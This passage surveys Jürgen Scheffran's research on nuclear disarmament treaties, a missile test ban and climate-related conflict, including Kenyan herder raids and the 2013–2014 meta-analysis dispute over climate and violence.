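Scheffran's *The Nuclear Weapons Convention* (2007) argues that abolition would make all states more secure by removing both nuclear weapons and the main incentive to develop them. States that rely on deterrence object that nuclear weapons have kept them safe. Scheffran's argument is strongest for states that fear nuclear attack, and weaker for a state that keeps nuclear weapons because a neighbour has a much larger conventional army, since disarmament would leave that army in place. His *The Nuclear Weapons Convention as a Process* (2010) proposes "umbrella negotiations" to coordinate separate steps towards abolition. Governments could then improve their relations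 as they disarmed, but the nuclear powers would still have to be willing to start.

### The prohibition treaty of 2017

They did not begin, and other states went ahead without them. UNIDIR's *A Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons* (2016) distinguished a comprehensive convention from a simpler ban treaty. The UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a ban, and in July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It shares the model's core prohibitions but leaves out most of the machinery:

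| | Model convention | 2017 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | After all nuclear-armed states and at least 65 states in total ratify | After 50 states ratify |
| Elimination | Five phases over 15 years | A plan for each state, within a limit of ten years that the parties set in 2022 |
| Inspection | A new agency with detailed powers | An authority that the parties still have to designate |
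| Missiles and bombers | Destruction or conversion | No rules |
| Withdrawal | Not allowed | Allowed with 12 months' notice |

Carlson (2017), in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, called the treaty historically important but "poorly executed", especially in its standards for inspection. It requires many non-nuclear states only to keep their existing IAEA agreements, which may give inspectors little access to undeclared sites. Müller (2018) compared the new treaty with the NPT in *Der Nukleare Nichtverbreitungsvertrag und der neue Kernwaffenverbotsvertrag* and thought that both supporters and opponents of the new treaty were overstating their case.

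Scheffran saw the missing machinery as work still to be done. In *Verification and security of transformation to a nuclear-weapon-free world*, Scheffran (2018) takes the new treaty as the framework for abolition and treats verification and security as one problem, as he had in 2010. Others have since added some detail. Philippe and Mian (2022) describe verification as a combination of political, institutional and technical arrangements through which a state demonstrates, at home and abroad, that it has disarmed irreversibly. Podvig (2022), in *Verifying Disarmament*, likewise expects a cooperative process in which technical tools mainly help the disarming state prove its commitment. Such a process makes hidden warheads a smaller problem when a government has decided to disarm, because that government wants others to believe it, but it helps little when a government joins under pressure.

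The treaty came into force in 2021. By December 2026, 101 countries had joined or were joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states was among them, nor were the NATO members, Japan, South Korea or Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection. The parties held their first review conference in New York, starting on 30 November. They agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

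The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. That same month, VCDNP's *Prospects for Nuclear Verification in Times of Uncertainty and Crises* (2026), an account of a workshop at a Vienna research centre, called the future of nuclear verification uncertain. By Scheffran's standard, which depends on trust as well as instruments, abolition is harder to verify now than in 2010.

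### A ban on missile tests

In June 2009 Scheffran and Bharath Gopalaswamy proposed a more limited measure, a ban on missile tests. North Korea had launched a long-range rocket that April, and in May Gopalaswamy had published an analysis of how the launch had been detected by infrasound, which is too low for people to hear. Lora Lumpe had already discussed a flight test ban in *Space Power Interests*, edited by Hayes (1997), to which Scheffran also contributed a chapter. In 2002 he co-wrote *Beyond Missile Defense* with Lichterman, Mian and colleagues for a working group that campaigned for a missile ban.

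Missile flight tests are much easier to observe than stockpiles. A missile can stay in storage for decades, and an inspector has to know which building to enter. Infrared satellites can detect the hot exhaust plume of a launch, and radar can follow the missile's path. A launch also produces sound waves and usually radio signals. A ban on flight tests would therefore need few inspections on the ground. It would also slow the development of new missiles, because engineers cannot fully trust a design that has never flown.

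Rockets that launch satellites pose a difficulty because they use much the same technology as long-range missiles. Observers can often tell the two apart by their trajectory, but a state could still learn a good deal about missiles from its space programme. According to an article published by the Acronym Institute, a test ban would be fair because it would apply the same rule to every country. Its effects would be less equal, since states with proven missiles could keep them while newcomers could not catch up. Kubiak (2019), in *Missile Control*, later suggested a narrower test ban for hypersonic vehicles, fast manoeuvrable weapons that few states had developed.

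### The scientists' networks

Scheffran did much of this work through scientists' associations. The oldest, Pugwash, has brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957 for private talks on nuclear dangers. It shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders. The Federation of German Scientists (VDW), founded in 1959 and linked to Pugwash, grew out of a protest by leading physicists against nuclear weapons for the West German army. It advises the public and politicians on the consequences of research.

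A younger generation organised during the missile debates of the 1980s. The German scientists' peace initiative began in 1983 and held the Göttingen congress a year later, where Scheffran and others presented their draft treaty on space weapons. The journal *Wissenschaft und Frieden*, which also began in 1983, publishes peace research for readers outside the universities, and Scheffran has long served on its editorial team. INES, an international network of engineers and scientists for global responsibility, followed in 1991, and its project on proliferation, INESAP, started in 1993.

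INESAP was the most important of these for the model convention. It had a base in Darmstadt, where Scheffran worked at IANUS, and its bulletin printed technical papers on topics such as measuring krypton-85. It also took the results to diplomats and submitted an earlier version of *Beyond Missile Defense* to an NPT meeting in 2002. The contacts lasted, and Zia Mian, who co-wrote that paper, and Alexander Glaser, an IANUS alumnus, later co-wrote *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser 2017), which urged negotiators to set principles for verified elimination.

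These networks gave a small group of researchers access to the United Nations. But the same people drafted the convention, studied whether it could work and campaigned for it, so their optimism needs outside support. Scheffran's article provides some of that support by using estimates from American scientific academies, including some that count against his case.

### The Climate-Nuclear Nexus

In 2015 Scheffran combined his two fields in *The Climate-Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the World Future Council, a foundation in Hamburg that promotes policies for future generations. His co-authors included Alyn Ware, who had also worked on the 2007 book about the convention. Scheffran and his co-authors argue that climate change and nuclear weapons aggravate each other. Climate change can add to tensions between states, including nuclear-armed ones, while arms spending and mistrust take money and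 goodwill away from climate policy. A nuclear war would also disrupt the climate, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight.

The last link has the strongest evidence. Climate modellers have calculated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could send about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and cool the Earth by more than one degree, which would damage harvests far from the fighting. The amount of soot is uncertain, but the physics is well understood. Nobody can calculate in the same way how much a drought raises the risk of nuclear war. India and Pakistan kept their 1960 treaty on sharing the Indus rivers through several wars, and India suspended it in 2025 after a militant attack in Kashmir, not because of a water shortage.

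The report also rejects nuclear power as a remedy for climate change, partly because the technology spreads materials and skills that a state could use for weapons. The model convention allows reactors, but it offers a separate protocol for states that want to give them up, with help in developing other energy sources. That help matters for the climate, because a country that closes its reactors and burns more coal lowers the weapons risk but worsens climate change.

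## Climate change and violent conflict

CLISEC, Scheffran's research group in Hamburg, studies whether climate change leads to violence and, if so, how. Scheffran took up this question long before the group existed. *Introduction* (Brauch and Scheffran, 2012), the opening chapter of a large volume on the subject, cites six publications on climate and security from the 1990s, two of them by Scheffran.

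### The steps from drought to violence

The group's best-known statement of the problem is *Climate Change and Violent Conflict* (2012), a short article in *Science* that Scheffran wrote with Michael Brzoska, Jasmin Kominek, P. Michael Link and Janpeter Schilling. It divides the path from climate to violence into four parts. Changes in the climate system, which includes temperature, rainfall, extreme weather and sea level, affect natural resources such as water, land and fish. Those resources affect human security, which here means people's food, health, income and livelihoods. When people become less secure, they may move away, protest, fight or cooperate, and their response makes society more or less stable.

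Suppose a drought dries out the pasture in a herding region. The herders lose animals and then income. They can sell their remaining stock, move, share a well with their neighbours or steal their neighbours' cattle. Their choice depends on many things besides the drought, including whether there is a market nearby, whether they own rifles and whether elders on both sides still talk. Violence can also make herders more vulnerable to drought. If raids close the market, they will be less able to cope with the next one.

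The article uses a standard definition of vulnerability, which combines how much climate change a place experiences (exposure), how strongly that affects it (sensitivity) and how well people can adjust (adaptive capacity). War does not change a region's exposure, but it can increase its sensitivity and reduce its adaptive capacity.

This framework sets out possible connections but does not predict how strong any of them is. Because it allows for both conflict and cooperation, almost any outcome is compatible with it. It is useful for identifying the steps researchers should look for that might link a dry year to deadly violence.

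### What earlier studies had found

*Past and future research on climate change and violent conflict*, a longer companion paper by the same five researchers, including Scheffran and Brzoska, tabulates 27 statistical studies published since 2004. Sixteen found a significant link between an environmental variable and conflict, six found none and five had ambivalent results.

The sixteen studies that found a link between climate and conflict are a majority, but they disagree on what the link is. Only two connect higher temperatures with more conflict. Three studies of past centuries in China and Europe connect colder periods with more conflict. Several studies of Africa found more violence when rain was plentiful, and one global study found that natural disasters made civil conflict less likely, because people in a crisis tended to cooperate.

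Researchers also contested the two studies that attributed conflict to heat. In 2009 Marshall Burke and colleagues reported that civil war in Africa between 1981 and 2002 was more common in warmer years. A year later Halvard Buhaug, a Norwegian political scientist, showed that the result did not hold for a longer period or for other definitions of conflict. The other study found that new civil conflicts in the tropics were twice as likely in El Niño years, when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm, as in the cooler La Niña years. Scheffran and colleagues asked whether El Niño causes additional conflicts or only changes when they break out.

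Most of the 27 studies used a dataset that counts a conflict only if at least one government takes part and at least 25 people die in battle in a year. The dataset leaves out riots, protests and cattle raids between herding communities, the kinds of violence that the Hamburg researchers thought climate change was most likely to affect.

They concluded cautiously that a significant part of the literature supports an influence of climate change on violence in at least some regions, but that the results for recent decades are ambiguous. The number of armed conflicts fell after the Cold War while the world grew warmer, probably because other changes, such as more international peacemaking, had a larger effect. They thought that much stronger warming could push societies past tipping points and make climate a major cause of war, but admitted that such predictions rest on "presumptions and not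 on evidence".

*Climate Change, Human Security and Violent Conflict* (2012), an 868-page volume introduced by Brauch and Scheffran, grew out of the conference that CLISEC held in November 2009. At least two anonymous reviewers read each paper. The chapters include a search for the most vulnerable places in Africa, a critique of forecasts of "climate refugees" and an application of the Hamburg framework to North Africa. Brauch and Scheffran warn against using the fall of ancient civilisations as a guide to the future, because man-made warming will add to the natural variations that those societies faced.

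### Livestock raids in north-west Kenya

The group's most detailed field research took place among the Turkana and the Pokot, two herding peoples who have raided each other's livestock for generations. *Raiding pastoral livelihoods* (Schilling, Opiyo and Scheffran, 2012) draws on interviews and discussions with 376 people between 2008 and 2011, including chiefs, elders, women, herders and officials. The researchers interviewed 21 raiders anonymously and without a recorder.

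Among the Turkana raiders, 78 per cent named hunger as their main motive, while three quarters of the Pokot raiders named wealth or dowry payments and the rest named land. The percentages fit a sample of nine Turkana and twelve Pokot, in which case 78 per cent would be seven people.

The weather explains some of this difference. When the researchers spoke to the raiders in late 2011, the long rains had failed in Turkana and most of the communities there were living on food aid, while West Pokot had received more rain than usual. Drought made raiding a matter of survival for the Turkana, but the Pokot went raiding in a year of good rain, so drought cannot be the only cause. The raiders may not have stated all their motives. Officials thought many of them sold stolen cattle to traders, which the raiders denied.

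Raiding had also changed for reasons unrelated to the climate. The average raiding party in Turkana shrank from 48 men in 2006 to 28 in 2009. Schilling and colleagues suggest that mobile phones made it harder to surprise a village with a large force, while demand for meat in the growing cities made small thefts more profitable. Automatic rifles had made the raids deadlier. A local organisation recorded 592 deaths in Turkana over those four years.

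The clearest evidence is that violence made people less able to cope with drought. Both groups avoided good pasture between their territories out of fear. Livestock markets stood unused, so herders could not sell animals before a dry spell. Women gathered fewer wild berries, an important food during drought, for fear of murder or rape. This is the backward link in the *Science* framework, and in Kenya it is easier to observe than the forward link from drought to violence.

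The researchers doubted that disarmament would work, since earlier attempts had been selective and had sometimes made matters worse. They recommended giving both groups reasons to stop raiding at the same time, because a community that stops alone is at a disadvantage.

### Oil in Turkana

In 2012 the British company Tullow Oil began exploring in the same region. *The nexus of oil, conflict, and climate change vulnerability of pastoral communities* (Schilling, Locham and colleagues, 2015) examined how this affected the herders. The team, which included Scheffran, spoke to 124 people in October 2013 and April 2014, most of them in three villages. People in Lokwamosing had only heard about the oil, drilling had recently started near Lopii, and people in Nakukulas had lived beside it the longest. The interviewers did not use the words "oil", "conflict" or "climate" until the villagers did. Tullow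 declined to be interviewed.

The researchers concluded that oil would probably make the villages more vulnerable to climate change, mainly because it competes with herding for water and land. Experience in Canada suggests producing one barrel of oil takes about three barrels of water, and Tullow hoped to produce 100,000 barrels a day. The company had also brought benefits, including water tanks, two classrooms and better roads.

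Villagers hoped for jobs above all, then water, though the chief of Lokwamosing had already heard that "where there is oil, there are conflicts". Tullow stated in 2013 that more than 800 of its 1,400 workers in Kenya came from the Turkana region, but people in Lopii and Nakukulas put the number of Turkana with direct jobs at between 4 and 15. The two figures may cover different areas and kinds of work. Disappointed hopes led to violence. People in Nakukulas blocked roads, and between the two research visits a crowd stormed an oil site and Tullow suspended work for several weeks.

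Comparing three villages was a sensible design, though they cannot represent the whole county. Hostility was greatest where the company had been longest. Drought had left people needing water and work, but the quarrel was about who would share in the oil. Schilling (2023) later found similar problems elsewhere in northern Kenya, where wildlife reserves and a wind park, planned with little local involvement, had brought new risks for herders.

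### The dispute over a general effect

While the Hamburg group studied particular places, three economists in the United States looked for a general pattern. In *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013) averaged the results of 60 studies in a meta-analysis. They concluded that heat and extreme rainfall increase many kinds of violence around the world.

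The studies they accepted compare each place with itself at different times. In simplified form, they use this equation:

conflict = β × climate + μ + θ + ε

Here β is the effect of climate on conflict, which the economists wanted to estimate. The constant μ accounts for lasting differences between places, such as a violent history, θ accounts for differences between periods, and ε is the unexplained remainder. This method avoids attributing lasting differences between countries such as Norway and Nigeria to the weather.

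They measured climate in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the weather in a place normally varies. For each standard deviation towards heat or extreme rain, the median estimate was 4 per cent more violence between individuals and 14 per cent more between groups. When they gave more weight to the more precise studies, the figures were 2.3 and 11.1 per cent. These are relative changes, so an 11.1 per cent increase would raise a 10 per cent annual risk of conflict to about 11.1 per cent, not 21.1.

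For temperature alone, the effect on violence between groups was 13.2 per cent. The economists expected most inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. If people reacted to lasting warming as they had to unusually hot years, this violence would increase by roughly a quarter to a half. Thomas Homer-Dixon, whose work in the 1990s shaped research on scarcity and violence, told Climate Central that the study made a compelling case, but stressed that climate is only one of many causes.

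The economists also rejected studies that held income constant. If heat causes wars only by making people poorer, a researcher who compares years with equal incomes will find no effect of heat. This reasoning is correct, but β then combines every path from climate to violence into a single number, and the Hamburg researchers wanted to know what the paths were.

Scheffran and four other Hamburg researchers were among the 26 people who signed *One effect to rule them all* (Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues, 2014), a critical comment on the economists' analysis. The critics argued that the pooled studies overlapped too much to count as independent evidence, since 19 of the 22 on modern group conflict included African countries. The studies also covered very different events, from non-violent land seizures to civil wars, and the critics compared averaging them to averaging the prices of apples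 and oranges. They also thought the sample favoured strong results, because the economists often took only one climate variable from a study that had tested several.

The critics then repeated the analysis for civil conflicts only. They included all the main climate variables and used the previous period's weather, so that the cause would come before the effect. The median effect fell to 3.5 per cent, which they could not distinguish from zero. They added that this did not mean climate had no influence on armed conflict.

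Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014), in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*, replied that they had already tested for overlap between studies, and that their result held even if every pair of studies was strongly correlated. Their model also allowed the effect to differ between places. They calculated that, for omissions to explain their result, they would have had to overlook more than 80 studies with results as negative as the most negative one in their sample. They said the critics had made a coding error that dropped a large temperature effect, and had ignored the effect of weather in the year a conflict occurred.

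Their most important objection was statistical. The critics had used the spread of results across studies as if it measured uncertainty about the average. In a group of 100 people with ages spread evenly from 1 to 100, individual ages vary enormously, but the average is known to within about six years. After correcting the errors, the economists obtained these figures:

| Analysis | Weather used | Change in conflict per standard deviation |
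|---|---|---|
| Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, all group conflict | Mostly the same period | 11.1% |
| Buhaug and colleagues, civil conflict | Previous period | 3.5%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Hsiang and colleagues, same studies, corrected | Previous period | 3.9% |
| Hsiang and colleagues, same studies | Both periods combined | 4.1% |
| Hsiang and colleagues, temperature only | Both periods combined | 11.2% |

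Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014), in *Climate and conflict*, conceded a minor coding error and some unclear explanations but maintained their main concerns.

The economists made the stronger case about the average effect, which is probably above zero. But the corrected figure of 3.9 per cent is much closer to the critics' 3.5 than to the original 11.1, so the choice of studies and variables makes a large difference. The average is also a poor guide to any particular country, because the effects vary so widely. In the economists' own 2013 analysis, the middle 90 per cent of estimated effects on group conflict ran from a 5 per cent decrease to a 32 per cent increase. The Hamburg group's question about local conditions is therefore more useful to a government deciding where to send help.

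### Where researchers look

*Sampling bias in climate–conflict research*, a 2018 literature review by Adams, Ide, Barnett and Detges, found that researchers mostly studied places that were already known for violence or were easy to work in, rather than those most at risk from climate change. Researchers who visit only violent places will tend to find violence wherever they find drought, and they may give those places a reputation for being naturally violent. This criticism applies to the Hamburg group's own fieldwork. Tobias Ide was associated with CLISEC and had earlier written *Violent climate or climate of violence* (2014), an article on Kenya and Sudan, with Scheffran and Schilling.

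Fieldworkers reasonably answer that anyone who wants to learn how a raid starts has to go where raids happen. Statistical studies that follow one place over time can also compare its peaceful years with its violent ones. But neither approach shows how often people get through a drought peacefully. To learn that, researchers would have to choose places by their weather rather than by whether they have had wars.

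Some of the opponents from 2014 later worked together on "Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict", a 2019 article in *Nature* whose authors included Scheffran, Burke and Buhaug. It drew on structured interviews with eleven experts from different disciplines. The experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, but considered poverty and weak government much more important. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 per cent of conflict risk over the past century. They put the chance that climate would substantially increase that risk at 13 per cent with two degrees of warming and 26 per cent with four. These figures are expert judgements, not measurements, but they are useful because people who had disagreed in public produced them together.

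More recent work focuses even more on local detail. Data on the same herding households in Kenya and Ethiopia over 40 seasons suggest why earlier studies disagreed about the effect of rain. Poor pasture increases raiding in dry seasons, and plentiful pasture increases it in the rainy seasons that follow. Drought insurance reduces raiding on average. Konaka's *Relational approach to the climate narratives and pastoral conflicts* (2026), an analysis of fighting between the Samburu and the Pokot from 2004 to 2013, still treats the link between climate and violence as a matter of debate.

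### Simulating conflict and cooperation

Scheffran also studies the steps with agent-based models, computer simulations in which many actors follow decision rules and affect one another. Unlike the states in Richardson's equations, each actor in Scheffran's models has a motivation, which depends on what it expects to gain or lose, and a capability, such as money, labour or weapons. It chooses how to use its resources, then adjusts that choice in the next round based on the result. Scheffran presented a paper on this approach, "Beyond Richardson", in 2018.

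In *Agent-Based Modeling of Environmental Conflict and Cooperation*, BenDor and Scheffran (2019) model a fishery, among other cases. Fishers decide how much effort to put into fishing, then adjust it according to what they earn from the catch. Each catch leaves fewer fish for everyone else. The modellers can compare fishers who pursue their own profit with fishers who agree to catch no more than the stock can replace.

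In a hypothetical example, a lake can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish and now holds 500, and at that level the stock grows by 100 tonnes a year. Two fishers who take 50 tonnes each can continue indefinitely. If each takes 80, both earn more at first, but the stock falls to 440 tonnes after one year and, because a smaller stock grows more slowly, to about 43 after six. In the seventh year there are not enough fish for even one of them to take 80 tonnes. A fisher who cuts back alone only leaves more for the other, so they need an agreement and a way to check the catch, much as states do in arms control.

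The Kenya studies used the same ideas without a simulation. A Turkana raider weighs the cattle he might capture against the risk of being shot, and if one community chooses raiding, the other has little choice but to raid too. Interviews like those in the Kenya studies can help modellers choose realistic rules. The models' results still depend on those rules, so the models are better for comparing policies than for forecasting where violence will break out.

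### Policy views

Scheffran treats climate change as a risk multiplier, a factor that worsens existing dangers without being their sole cause. In the *Science* article, he and his co-authors write that it can aggravate conflicts "without directly causing them". The Kenyan evidence fits this description, since the raids predate the recent droughts. If poverty, weapons and bad government turn a drought into violence, governments can reduce the danger by dealing with those problems while they cut emissions.

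He takes a similar view of migration. Scheffran and colleagues found no consensus on whether people who flee environmental damage bring violence with them, and preferred to treat migration as a way of adapting. Migrants can send home money that helps their families through bad years. This argument is most convincing when people can choose when to leave and where to go. Along two rivers in the Kenyan study area, conflict had forced 78 per cent of herders to take their animals to water in Uganda, and the researchers feared that crowding there could cause new disputes.

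As in 2009, Scheffran preferred cooperation to military responses. He and his colleagues warned that a military approach could damage the conditions for cooperation and leave less money for cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. They supported this warning more by reasoning than by examples. Treating climate change as a security issue has also had benefits. It brought the subject back before the UN Security Council in 2011, although Russia and China objected to discussing it there.

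Scheffran is also cautious about climate engineering, which, like biofuels and nuclear power, could lead to conflict. One state could act alone and others could suffer the side effects. If a drought followed a neighbour's attempt to cool the planet, the affected government might blame the neighbour. Neither side could easily prove whether the drought would have happened anyway, so the dispute would be hard to settle.
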